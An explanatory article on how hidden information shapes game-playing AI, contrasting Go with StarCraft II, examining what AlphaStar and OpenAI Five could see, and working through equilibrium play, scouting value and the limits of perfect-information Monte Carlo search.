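# Full and partial information in game-playing AI: training, measurement and what counts as strong play

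## Games with and without hidden information

Go and StarCraft II have both been major tests for artificial intelligence researchers, but they differ in how much a player can see. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and both can see every stone. Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft II is a computer war game. In its usual competitive form, two players mine resources, construct buildings, raise armies and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Each player sees the enemy only where their own units are close enough. Game theorists call Go a game of perfect information and StarCraft II a game of imperfect information. This difference affects how a program should play, how researchers can train it, and how much evidence a win provides.

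### What is true, what a player sees, what a player can work out

Sixty moves into a game of Go, the *state* is everything true at that moment that affects how the game can continue: the stones on the board, whose turn it is, any prisoners that count towards the score, and any point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. An *observation* is the part of the state that a player is shown at a given moment, and a player's *history* is all of that player's observations and actions so far. In Go, all three give a player nearly the same information about how the game can continue. A newcomer who takes over at move sixty and is told about the prisoners and the forbidden point knows, in principle, as much about the state as the original player did.

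Suppose a player sends a worker into the enemy base four minutes into a StarCraft game. The worker sees two barracks, which train infantry, before it dies. A minute later, the player's observation contains only their own units and buildings and the bare terrain. The state also contains the enemy's army and stock of minerals, and perhaps a new factory in a far corner. The two barracks are no longer in the observation, but they are still in the history, and a player who forgets them plays worse.

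Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, define an *information set* as the set of positions that a player cannot tell apart from their observations. In Go, this set always contains one position. In the StarCraft example, it contains a position for every enemy base and army that could have grown from two barracks in a minute. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, also requires the same actions to be available at every position in the set, because otherwise the player could tell the positions apart by their legal moves.

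A *belief* assigns a probability to each state that fits the history. A StarCraft player might give 60 per cent to an infantry attack, 30 per cent to a second enemy base and the remaining 10 per cent to more unusual possibilities. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns a history into probabilities of actions. In Go a policy needs only the current state as input, but in StarCraft it needs more than the current observation.

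### Perfect information, complete information and chance

People often confuse three properties. Rasmusen (2009), in lecture slides on game theory, calls information *perfect* when every information set has a single member, so that each player always knows exactly where they are in the game. *Complete* information originally meant that all players know the rules, including what each outcome pays. Economists now mostly use a narrower test, prompted by John Harsanyi's 1967 work. Under this test, information is incomplete if chance makes the first move and at least one player does not see it. An ordinary poker deal therefore makes the information incomplete, even though everyone knows the rules. The older sense is more useful for Go and StarCraft. Both sides know the rules and what counts as winning, so information is complete in both games, but it is perfect only in Go.

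A game can involve chance without hiding information. In backgammon, both players see each roll and each move. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, treats the dice as the moves of an extra "chance player" and counts a game as one of perfect information if the players observe all moves, including those of chance. Some authors don't count any game with dice as one of perfect information, since nobody knows a roll before it happens. But unknown future rolls pose a different problem from hidden information, because a backgammon player can average over the possible rolls without having to infer what the opponent already holds.

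Simultaneous moves also make information imperfect, as Rasmusen points out, because each player acts without knowing the other's choice. StarCraft therefore would not quite be a game of perfect information even without the rule that hides the enemy. Each side would still act without knowing what orders the other was giving at that instant, though it would learn of them a fraction of a second later.

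### One agent that cannot see everything

The standard model for a single decision-maker is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it in two layers. The first consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the second layer, the agent receives an observation instead of seeing the state, and the probability of that observation depends on the action and the state it leads to. *Partial observability* means that the agent's observation does not determine the state.

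After each action and observation the agent can revise its belief *b* by Bayes's rule:

new *b*(s′) ∝ P(observation | s′, action) × Σ P(s′ | s, action) · *b*(s)

The sum runs over the states s where the agent might have been, and the result is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row. The third is a goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A step east works nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and an agent at the edge stays put if it cannot move. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it steps east and does not see the goal, these beliefs become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, because a step east from square 2 would usually have reached the goal. After a second step east, again without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The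 agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though all the squares it has seen look the same.

This example shows why memory matters. An agent that chooses its action from its latest observation alone must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing at random helps a little, because it stops the agent from going round in fixed loops, but remembering helps far more. Kaelbling and colleagues also show that a correctly computed belief contains all the useful information in the history, so a policy can work from the belief alone.

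*AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, notes that the rigorous treatment of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) is workable only in small toy problems. Systems for larger problems have to approximate, for instance by sampling likely states or by training a network with some form of memory.

### Several players

To model an opponent with plans of its own, which a POMDP does not include, game theorists draw the game as a tree in which each branch is a move and each node is a full sequence of moves by everyone. They usually call this sequence a history, a broader use of the word than one player's record. They then group the nodes into information sets, separately for each player. A policy gives a probability for each available action at every information set. These probabilities must be the same for all nodes in a set because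 the player cannot tell the nodes apart.

What a player should infer from an observation in a game also depends on the opponent's policy, whereas the chance of a failed step in the row of squares is fixed. In an example from Rasmusen, chance picks version A, B or C of the payoffs for two players, Smith and Jones, with probabilities of 70, 10 and 20 per cent. Smith sees which version it is, but Jones sees only whether Smith then plays Large or Small. If Smith plays Large in A and B and Small in C, seeing Large should raise Jones's belief in A from 70 per cent to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5 per cent. If Smith played Large in every version, Jones would learn nothing from seeing it, and the belief would stay at 70 per cent. Similarly, a StarCraft player who sees two barracks needs some idea of which plans begin with two barracks and who might build them as a bluff.

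*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) points out that the classical game tree does not record what a player knows while somebody else is moving, or which information is public. The paper's alternative starts from a changing world state, as a POMDP does, and gives every player a stream of observations split into public and private parts. This is closer to how a program plays a video game, where observations arrive all the time.

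### Fog of war, scouting and memory in StarCraft

In *StarCraft II*, a rule called *fog of war* hides enemy units outside the sight range of a player's own units. Players therefore have to send units to scout if they want to understand the opponent's strategy and react to it, as Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe in the paper with which the AI company DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to researchers. A human player's attention is also limited by the camera, which shows one part of the map in detail next to a coarse overview of the whole.

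A worker sent across the map to scout is not mining, and it may not come back. The POMDP model handles this trade-off without special treatment because it treats every action as partly changing the world and partly gathering information. A good policy weighs what the scout might learn against the minerals it won't collect.

Lin, Gehring and colleagues (2017) collected some 65,000 recorded games of the original StarCraft in *STARDATA*. They name three tasks that the fog of war creates for players: reconstructing the hidden state from partial sightings, controlling what can be seen, and using the opponent's limited view to hide a strategy. They judge professional players to be very efficient at all three. Most of the recorded games last between 10 and 20 minutes, so players may have to remember an early sighting for a long time.

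AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached StarCraft II's top human league in 2019, handled hidden information through memory. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a policy that took in all observations and actions since the start of the game and passed them through a recurrent network, which carries an internal summary from one step to the next. The design doesn't compute an explicit belief about what is hidden, so the network had to learn what to retain about unseen units.

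These results are several years old, but researchers still use the setting. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a language-model agent a second model that predicts what the player will observe shortly after a proposed action. The agent can then revise the action before taking it.

### What else separates StarCraft from Go

It is tempting to put every difficulty of StarCraft down to the fog. The two games differ in too many other ways for that.

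| | Go | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from a player | Nothing | Enemy units out of sight |
| Timing | Alternating turns | Both sides act at once, in game steps of about 45 milliseconds |
| Choices at one decision | At most 361 points, or a pass | About 10^8 or 10^26, depending on the interface |
| Length | Around a hundred moves a side | Thousands of actions in some ten minutes |
| Possible states | About 10^170 | About 10^1685 by one estimate |
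| Chance | None | Slight |
| Result | Known at the end | Known at the end |

The 2017 paper's figure of 10^8 choices counts what a player can do by pointing and clicking on a screen. In the AlphaStar paper's figure of 10^26, a single action consists of one of several hundred action types, any subset of the player's units to carry it out, a target, and the moment at which the program will next look and act. The subsets account for much of the total, since thirty units alone allow about a billion of them. Both figures are for the same game, so they reflect the interface as much as StarCraft itself.

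The number of states is an even weaker guide. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, repeats the estimate of 10^1685 states for StarCraft, but Goodman and colleagues doubt that such numbers are a good measure of difficulty. Moving one Go stone by one point can reverse the result of a game, whereas moving a StarCraft soldier by a metre usually changes almost nothing, so a great many StarCraft states are nearly identical. Goodman and colleagues also class StarCraft II as a game of chance because combat damage is random. The 2017 paper, which Blizzard staff helped write, calls the game mostly deterministic and names small variations in weapon speed and update order as the main exceptions.

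The length and speed of StarCraft probably matter more than its hidden information. A player decides early which units to build and may not learn whether the choice was sound until the armies meet, many minutes and thousands of actions later. A learning program has to trace a loss back to its cause across all those steps. It also has to act within a fraction of a second, while a Go program can search ahead for as long as its clock allows. If a method that works in Go fails in StarCraft, hidden information is one of several possible causes.

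### Taking sight away from chess and Go

*Phantom Go* allows a cleaner comparison because it keeps the usual rules of Go but hides each player's stones from the other. *Learning opening books in partially observable games* (2016) describes a referee who keeps a reference board that neither player sees. If a move is legal, the referee places it on that board and the turn passes. If it is illegal, for instance because an enemy stone already occupies the point, the referee says so and the player tries another. The game remains a testbed, and *MAPLE* (2026) uses it to study learning methods first developed for games with perfect information.

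In *fog-of-war chess*, each player sees only the squares that their own pieces occupy or can legally move to, plus a few others in special cases involving pawns. Zhang and Sandholm, whose program for the game is the strongest so far, calculate that an information set often reaches a million positions and can reach a billion, compared with one in ordinary chess. Its size can jump from hundreds to millions and fall back to hundreds within a few moves, as pieces gain and lose lines of sight.

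Fog-of-war chess and Phantom Go keep the turns, small board and modest list of moves of their parent games, so changes in how programs must play are much easier to attribute to hidden information. The rules are close to those of the parent games but not identical. Fog-of-war chess has no check or checkmate. A player wins by capturing the king, and may move their own king into an attack without knowing it. A player also wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move, which is a draw in ordinary chess, so some endings that are drawn in chess are worth playing for a win. Phantom Go stays closer to the original rules but adds a new kind of action: a player can try a move to gain information, because a rejected move often reveals a stone and doesn't use up the turn.

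### Self-play and the critic

Most of the strong programs for these games learned at least partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its policy according to the rewards that its actions bring. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines *self-play* as training against copies or past versions of the program itself, so the opposition improves along with the learner. Self-play can also produce cycles in which version A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. To counter this, AlphaStar's designers trained it against a large pool of earlier and specialised opponents. Its reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game, which is very little to learn from after thousands of actions. Many programs are therefore trained alongside a second network, the *critic*, which predicts the final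 result from each point in the game. If a game turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actions that led there more likely, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The critic does not choose moves, and the finished program can play without it, so during training the critic can be given information that a player is not allowed to see.

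## Four meanings of "seeing the whole map"

When people say a program "sees the whole map", they may mean any of four things. With *full-state access*, the program reads the true state of the game while it plays, without fog. With a *no-camera view*, the fog stays, but the program sees everything its own units see at once, without moving a camera. With *structured input*, the program receives lists of units and numbers instead of a picture. With *training-only access*, also called privileged information, the designers use hidden information to train the program but withhold it during play. Only full-state access breaks the rules of the game. The other three can occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

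### Playing without the fog

*StarCraft II* has a built-in computer opponent that follows hand-written rules and has ten difficulty levels. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) note that at the three strongest levels it cheats by getting extra resources or privileged vision. According to the fan-run StarCraft Wiki, at the level called "Vision" it sees the player's units, and at the level called "Resources" it both sees them and mines extra resources.

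An opponent like this does not need to scout. If the player hides a factory in a far corner, the program can prepare for the units it builds. A human cannot legally get the same information, because moving the camera over a fogged area does not reveal the enemy units in it. Researchers therefore treat these levels as a separate class. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for programs that learn from recorded games, used the "very hard" level as a test opponent because it is the strongest level without an unfair advantage.

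Full-state access does not guarantee strong play, however. Vinyals and colleagues describe the built-in opponent's strategies as narrow and easy to exploit.

### Playing without the camera

The software that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017 gave researchers two interfaces to the game. The main one imitated what a human player sees, with a detailed screen and a coarse minimap. The other, the *raw* interface, returned a list of all visible units on the map with their type, owner, coordinates and health. The fog still applied, but there was no camera. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that in comparisons with humans this access counts as "cheating", since it "offers significant additional information".

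The extra information in a no-camera view is whatever a human would have to look for. In the 2017 interface, the minimap shows who owns a unit, but its type and hit points appear only on the main screen. Players therefore spend much of their effort looking around. In the 800,000 recorded games that Vinyals and colleagues studied, moving the camera was the most frequent action and made up 43 per cent of the total. If an enemy transport drops four soldiers beside a player's workers while the two armies are fighting on the other side of the map, a human sees some dots on the minimap and has to choose which place to look at. A program with a no-camera view reads the type and health of every visible unit in both places at the same step. The program has not broken the fog rule, because a human could have found any one of these facts by looking in the right spot, though no human could look in every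 spot at once.

AlphaStar had this kind of view in December 2018, when it won all ten of its games against the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the result, explains that the program could observe its own units and the opponent's *visible* units without moving a camera, "effectively playing with a zoomed out view of the game". Fog still hid the opponent's other units, though the phrase "zoomed out" may have encouraged the common misreading that AlphaStar could see through it. The announcement also includes a picture of MaNa's side of a game, with a note that the agent had no access to it.

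DeepMind argued that AlphaStar nevertheless had a focus of attention, because it "switched context" about 30 times a minute, much like the two professionals. This figure seems to describe where the program was acting, and it does not change how much information the program received. A human who turns to one battle loses the details of the other, but AlphaStar kept receiving the details of both.

### Numbers instead of a picture

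An agent can receive structured input and still have to move a camera, as the test agents in the 2017 paper did. They received the game as *feature layers*, grids of numbers that each give one property, such as unit type or hit points. The layers show the map from directly above, while the human screen shows it at an angle, so an agent saw slightly more at the front of the screen and slightly less at the back. To check that this was not a great handicap, Vinyals and colleagues themselves played the game through the layers. They found that a 64 by 64 grid was enough to pick out and control small units.

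A program with structured input does not have to recognise a unit from its picture or judge its health from a coloured bar. This helps most when units crowd together. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021), a critique based on AlphaStar's published games and a small reproduction of its code, gives the example of Zerglings, small, fast attackers that can almost cover one another on the screen. Aircraft can also hide the ground units beneath them. A human may click on the wrong unit, whereas the program receives a list with a separate entry for each one. Structured input breaks no rule, and Go programs also receive the board as numbers. It hardly matters in Go because a human can easily read every stone, but in StarCraft reading the screen quickly is part of the skill.

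Structured input often comes with structured commands, which are easy to confuse with what the program can see. Through the raw interface, a program can order a unit by its identifier, without first finding it and clicking on it. Liu trained a small network to produce as many workers as possible within 4,500 game steps. It improved quickly with commands of this kind, but made no visible progress when it had to select units and move the camera as a human does, even with three times as much training. The experiment concerns control more than sight, and the task is a tiny part of the game, but it shows how much the interface can affect learning even when the fog stays the same.

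### Extra information during training only

During training, AlphaStar's critic received the opponent's observations as well as the player's own, as the 2019 paper states. The December 2018 version probably worked the same way, since DeepMind mentions a "centralised value baseline", and "centralised" usually means that a critic draws on more than one player's view. The critic takes no part in play, so AlphaStar broke no rule and had no extra information during a game. The opponent's observations improved the feedback it received while learning.

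Human players can also learn from full information, because a StarCraft replay shows what the fog of war hid. Vinyals and colleagues report that professionals routinely review every game they play, including the ones they win. But a professional can study only a few replays in an evening, while AlphaStar's critic had both sides' observations throughout its training.

### AlphaStar's camera in 2019

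The version of AlphaStar that reached the top league in 2019 had a kind of camera, a window of 32 by 20 game units that it moved as one of its actions. The window covered about a sixth of a small 64 by 64 map. The program received full details of visible enemy units inside the window, but only the owner, position and *display type* of those outside it.

A display type describes how a unit is shown, not what kind of unit it is. The Docs.rs programming reference page *Enum rust_sc2::unit::DisplayType* lists four possible values: visible, snapshot, hidden and placeholder. A snapshot is the dimmed image left when something disappears into the fog. AlphaStar could therefore tell where an enemy unit was outside the window, but the unit's entry did not include whether it was a worker or a tank. A human gets similar information from the minimap, but sees a dot where AlphaStar received exact coordinates.

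AlphaStar was less restricted in controlling its own units. It could select any set of them anywhere on the map, whereas humans can do this less flexibly, by assigning units to numbered groups in advance. It could also aim some orders outside the window more accurately than a human can, though its aim inside the window was less precise than a human's. It could construct a building only if the site was in view. Vinyals and colleagues add that the interface showed some facts that humans must infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of a visible enemy unit, the time until a weapon can fire again, and units hidden behind others.

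Liu calls this a "fake camera". His main objection is that AlphaStar could still see and select its own units outside the window, so the window limited its view of the enemy much more than its view of its own side. AlphaStar still received the health of every worker in a base outside the window, whereas a human who looks away from a base sees little of what happens there.

Liu also argues that AlphaStar could move the window more easily than humans could, because it had no mouse to move. Humans either click on the minimap, which takes the mouse away from the fighting, or scroll from the edge of the screen, which is slower and uses more actions. In the games of AlphaStar's final Protoss version (Protoss is one of the three races), about 68 per cent of its actions were not camera moves, compared with 51 per cent for its opponents. Liu multiplies these shares by each side's rate of useful actions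 and gets about 124 useful non-camera actions a minute for AlphaStar and 78 for the humans. This assumes that camera moves make up the same share of useful actions as of all actions, so the gap of 58 per cent is a rough estimate.

The AlphaStar team saw the interface differently. Vinyals and colleagues say that the program did not seem to exploit its extra powers of selection and aiming, because it had first learned to play by imitating humans. Wünsch, who advised the team and co-wrote the paper, said that with the camera AlphaStar no longer always caught everything when he attacked in several places at once. This suggests that the window did limit the program's attention, though he was not a neutral judge. Liu's description of what the window left open is still accurate, and the paper's account of the interface supports it, but "partial camera" would be a fairer name than "fake camera".

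Neither version of the interface gave AlphaStar information that the game's rules hide from players. In an exhibition game in January 2019, MaNa kept an invisible scout in the base of an early version of AlphaStar with a camera. Liu reports that the program never reacted to it. A program with full-state access would have had the scout in its list of units.

### OpenAI Five

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and each player controls one "hero". Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, and its members share what they see. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions in April 2019, controlled each of its team's five heroes with a separate copy of the same network.

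*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that each of OpenAI Five's five copies received some 16,000 values about seven times a second. These covered up to 189 units, the heroes' abilities and items, and the surrounding terrain. The designers took care to include only information that a human could also find, so the input omitted units in the fog, and they left out a few small things that humans can see. Each copy received all of this information at every step, while a human has to click on different parts of the map and open menus to find it. OpenAI Five therefore had a no-camera view and structured input, but not full-state access. Teamwork was also easier because the five copies had almost identical inputs, while human teammates have to tell one another what they have noticed.

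Berner and colleagues do not think these differences matter much to the comparison with humans. They chose structured input to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have multiplied the computation needed. These are good reasons, but they don't show that the advantage was small.

The team also changed which information it allowed during the project. In August 2018, seven weeks into a training run that lasted almost ten months, it removed some inputs that it lists as "cheating" observations, and the same network went on learning without them. The critic was part of the same network as the policy and received the same input, so it saw nothing of the opposing team that the policy didn't. Hidden information did shape the training in a limited way through the reward, which counted such things as collected resources and subtracted what the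 opposing team had earned, some of it presumably out of sight.

### Hard cases

Some advantages don't fit neatly under any of the four headings. A useful comparison is a hypothetical player with the same units in the same places who can stop the clock, look wherever the rules allow and take notes. If a program reads a fact during play that this player could not have known, it has some degree of full-state access. Otherwise, its advantage lies in attention, reading or memory.

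Perfect memory of past sightings passes this test, because everything remembered is already in the player's history. The game also helps humans remember. Once they have explored an area, its fog turns from black to grey and continues to show enemy buildings as they last saw them. AlphaStar received these snapshots too, but enemy units that moved into the fog disappeared from its list. OpenAI Five, by contrast, continued to receive the last observation of an enemy hero that had vanished, along with the time since the sighting. Such records can go out of date, since the real unit behind a snapshot may have moved or changed, according to Docs.rs' *Enum sc2::DisplayType*, another reference page for programmers. Perfect memory is therefore not one of the four kinds of sight, but it is an advantage over forgetful humans and some programs. Most of the agents that Mathieu and colleagues tested had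 no memory, so they depended on whatever the interface continued to show.

*Exact hit points* are a case of structured input if the unit is on the screen, since a human can also see its health there, only less quickly. If a program also gets the hit points of units elsewhere on the map, it has a no-camera view as well. Data on armour upgrades can reveal a little of the hidden state. AlphaStar could read these upgrades directly from the game, even for an enemy unit that had only just come into view, whereas a human might not yet have seen enough to infer them. Berner and colleagues were stricter with facts that Dota 2 does not display but a player can estimate, such as the time since a unit last attacked. They wrote scripts to estimate these from visible information alone.

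Every human player sees the whole map in the literal sense of having a *minimap* that covers it. The fog applies to the minimap too, so it doesn't give access to the full game state. OpenAI Five received its minimap as a 10 by 10 grid of tiles, with how much of each tile was visible and counts of the units in it. This is ordinary minimap information in a structured form.

The access a *replay viewer* gives depends on when someone uses it. A player who could open one during a game and see both sides would have full-state access. After the game, it is a normal study aid for a human and can be a source of training-only access for a program. But learning from replays doesn't have to involve hidden information. For example, Mathieu and colleagues split each recorded game into two training examples, one from each player's side.

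The table applies the four meanings to these systems, with a human professional for comparison.

| | Full-state access | No-camera view | Structured input | Training-only access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II's built-in levels with privileged vision | Yes | Yes, and without the fog | Yes | None, as the rules are hand-written |
| Test agents of the 2017 paper | No | No | Yes, as grids | No |
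| AlphaStar, December 2018 | No | Yes | Yes, as a list of units | Probably, in the critic |
| AlphaStar, final version of 2019 | No | In part: full for its own units, limited for enemy units outside the window | Yes, as a list of units | Yes, in the critic |
| OpenAI Five, April 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Only through the reward |
| Human professional | No | No | No | Replays, after the game |

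## How hidden information changes the best way to play

An invented game shows why hidden information calls for a different kind of play. An attacker secretly builds either air or ground units. Before the attack arrives, a defender has time to build either anti-air or anti-ground weapons, but not both. Both players know the table below, which gives the defender's chance of winning in each case.

| | Attacker builds air | Attacker builds ground |
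|---|---|---|
| Defender builds anti-air | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Defender builds anti-ground | 0.2 | 0.8 |

StarCraft players face more complicated versions of this choice. According to *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes a program that plays the game, the fog of war makes some decisions very difficult, such as which army to build to counter the opponent's.

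### Why players randomise

Suppose the defender always builds anti-air weapons. An attacker who notices will build ground units, and the defender will win 40 per cent of the games. Always building anti-ground weapons is worse, because the attacker will switch to air and the defender will win only 20 per cent. The defender can do better by choosing at random.

Let *p* be the probability that the defender builds anti-air. The defender's chance of winning is then 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), or 0.2 + 0.7*p*, against air units, and 0.4*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*), or 0.8 − 0.4*p*, against ground units. Raising *p* helps against air and hurts against ground, so the worst case is best where the two chances are equal:

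0.2 + 0.7*p* = 0.8 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 6/11

The defender now wins with probability 0.582 whatever the attacker builds. The attacker can reason in the same way. If the attacker builds air with probability *q*, the defender wins with probability 0.4 + 0.5*q* using anti-air and 0.8 − 0.6*q* using anti-ground. These probabilities are equal at *q* = 4/11, where the defender again wins with probability 0.582.

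Together the two policies form an *equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The defender could announce the 6/11 in advance and lose nothing, as long as the choice made in each game stays secret.

The defender builds anti-air more often than not, even though the attacker builds air in only 4 games out of 11. This is because preparing for the wrong attack lowers the defender's chance by 0.7 if the attack comes by air, but only by 0.4 if it comes by ground.

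Equilibrium play is safe, but it does not always win the most games. If an attacker builds air half the time out of habit, a defender who always builds anti-air wins 65 per cent of games, compared with 58.2 per cent for equilibrium play. But the attacker may notice and change strategy. A policy's *exploitability* is how much it loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who plays the best reply to it. Always building anti-air wins 40 per cent of games against the best reply, so its exploitability is 0.582 − 0.4 = 0.182.

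A real defender might also build some of each weapon. If that combination won more than 58.2 per cent of the time against each kind of attack, it would be better than choosing randomly between the two pure defences. The example leaves this option out, but many hidden choices can't be split so easily.

In Go, a player never needs to randomise, because there is always a move that is best even if the opponent knows it is coming. In the board game Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, note that strong Stratego play, by contrast, needs a lot of randomising, so competent players beat top players more often than they do in chess. This is one reason the researchers tested their program against a champion over 20 games.

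### What scouting and concealment are worth

Suppose a scout shows the defender what the attacker is building in time to prepare. The defender now wins with probability 0.9 against air units and 0.8 against ground units. An attacker who knows about the scout will always build ground units, so the defender wins 80 per cent of the games. An attacker who doesn't know still builds air units 4 times in 11, so the defender wins 4/11 × 0.9 + 7/11 × 0.8, or 83.6 per cent.

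Sight therefore adds 0.218 to the defender's chance of winning if the attacker knows about it, and 0.255 if the attacker doesn't. The defender should scout as long as what it gives up to do so lowers its chance of winning by less than sight raises it. Skilled players of real strategy games give scouting a high priority, according to *Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012).

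*Clear the Fog* (2018), a study of prediction in StarCraft, reports that scouts often die too soon to give a full picture of the opponent's plans. If the scout in the example gets through only half the time, and the defender learns nothing when it fails, the defender's chance of winning is 0.709, halfway between 0.582 and 0.836. (When the scout fails, the defender should build anti-air 5 times in 11 instead of 6 in 11, because the scout already makes air attacks riskier.) Against an attacker who knows about the scout, greater reliability helps the defender only until the scout gets through six times in seven. From then on, the attacker does best to build ground units every time, and the defender wins 80 per cent of games.

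Hiding the build is worth as much to the attacker as seeing it is to the defender. The attacker wins 41.8 per cent of games when the build is hidden and 20 per cent when the attacker knows the defender will see it. It can therefore be worth putting a factory in a distant corner, or sending soldiers to chase a scout, even if this delays the attack. The defender also benefits from hiding its weapons. If the attacker could see them before choosing what to build, the defender's best choice would be anti-air, with a 40 per cent chance of winning.

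The defender also benefits from hiding a successful scout, gaining the difference between 83.6 and 80 per cent if the attacker doesn't know about it. A defender who visibly reacts to every sighting may win the current game but lose this advantage in the next one against the same opponent.

### Why a position has no value of its own

The best move in Go is the one that leads to the best position, though finding it is hard. This rule works because every position has a value, the result that follows if both players play perfectly from there. The value does not depend on how the players reached the position or on what they might have done in some other game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) point out in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that nearly every program for games of perfect information relies on this property. Researchers used it to divide checkers into independent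 parts and solve the whole game.

The same method fails for the attacker in the air-or-ground game, because how good an action is depends partly on how often the player chooses it. At equilibrium, the defender wins with probability 0.582 whether the attacker builds air or ground. Because the two values are equal, a program that looks one move ahead would rate always building ground as highly as building air exactly 4 times in 11. But once the defender expects the attacker to always build ground, the attacker's chance of winning with ground units falls from 0.418 to 0.2.

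*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows this problem in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win counts double if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper 40 per cent of the time each and scissors 20 per cent. Each action then has an average result of zero, and a program can't work out the proportions from these three zeros alone.

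The defender may see the same screen in two games, with no enemy in sight and an attack on the way, but the position's value can be very different depending on what the defender believes about the attack. If the defender believes that an air attack has a probability of 0.1, anti-ground weapons win with probability 0.74. If the probability is 0.8, anti-air weapons win with probability 0.8. At 4/11, both choices win with probability 0.582, which is the lowest that the defender's best choice can do under any belief. The attacker's equilibrium policy leads the defender to hold this belief.

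The defender's belief depends on the attacker's policy, which depends on what else the attacker could have done. Brown and Sandholm demonstrate this with a game called Coin Toss. The first player sees how a coin lands and can either sell it or play on. Selling earns the first player 50 cents on average if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents on average if it landed tails. If the first player plays on, the opponent guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The opponent should guess heads 25 per cent of the time and tails 75 per cent. Playing on then earns the first player exactly as much as selling, whichever way the coin landed.

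If the selling prices are swapped, so that selling tails earns 50 cents and selling heads loses 50 cents, the guesser should switch to guessing heads 75 per cent of the time and tails 25 per cent. The guessing part of the game has not changed, and the chance to sell has passed by the time the guesser acts, so a program that studied only the guessing part could not tell which of these policies was right.

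One solution is to treat beliefs as part of the position. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues explain this with a game in which two players are each privately dealt one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In an equivalent version, neither player looks at the cards. On each turn, a player tells a referee the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee looks at the player's actual card and chooses an action at random using the probabilities for that card. Both players hear the probabilities and see the action, so they can update their beliefs about both cards in the same way. This version is a game of perfect information, and each of its positions has a single value if one player's gain is the other's loss.

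This makes the description of each position much larger. Here it includes 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold, and a single "move" in the second version has 156 probabilities. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that a program must learn one value for each state when information is perfect. When information is imperfect, the program starts from what is public and a probability distribution over what each player might privately know, and it must learn a value for each of those private situations.

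### Planning by guessing the hidden state

A simpler approach is to guess the missing information and then play as if the guess were true. *Perfect information Monte Carlo* (PIMC) does this many times. In a card game, the program deals the unseen cards at random in ways that fit what it has seen so far. It solves each deal as if all the cards were face up, averages the results for each action across the deals, and chooses the action with the highest average. "Monte Carlo" refers to the random sampling. This approach lets the program reuse the fast search methods developed for games like chess.

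The method's first big success was in bridge. Ginsberg's *GIB* (2001) describes a program of the same name that played about as well as human experts and was the strongest bridge program in the world at the time. An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that GIB competed at the 1998 world championship in a contest against 34 of the best card players, who had two days to solve 12 problems. GIB led at the halfway point and finished twelfth.

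In the same year, Frank and Basin published a detailed critique of the approach, *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1998). They used bridge to show that it leads to two kinds of mistake, called *strategy fusion* and *non-locality*. Neither goes away with more guesses. In the abstract of an earlier version, they conclude that such methods "must lead to suboptimal performance".

**Strategy fusion** means that the program plans as if it could choose a different action in each guessed state, even though it can't tell those states apart. Suppose the defender in the air-or-ground game can also attack early, which wins with probability 0.70, instead of waiting to prepare. The planner guesses that the opponent is building air in 4 cases out of 11 and ground in the other 7. It assumes it will build anti-air in the air cases and win with probability 0.9, and build anti-ground in the ground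 cases and win with probability 0.8. The average is 0.836, so the planner waits.

But the defender must prepare without knowing which case is real. It has to use the same policy in both cases, so waiting is worth only 0.582. Refusing the early attack therefore lowers the planner's chance of winning by 0.118. Even a million guesses would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.836 more precise.

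This error changes the planner's decision only when the early attack's probability of winning is between 0.582 and 0.836. If that probability were 0.5, the planner would correctly wait, even though it overestimates its chances. If it were 0.9, the planner would correctly attack early.

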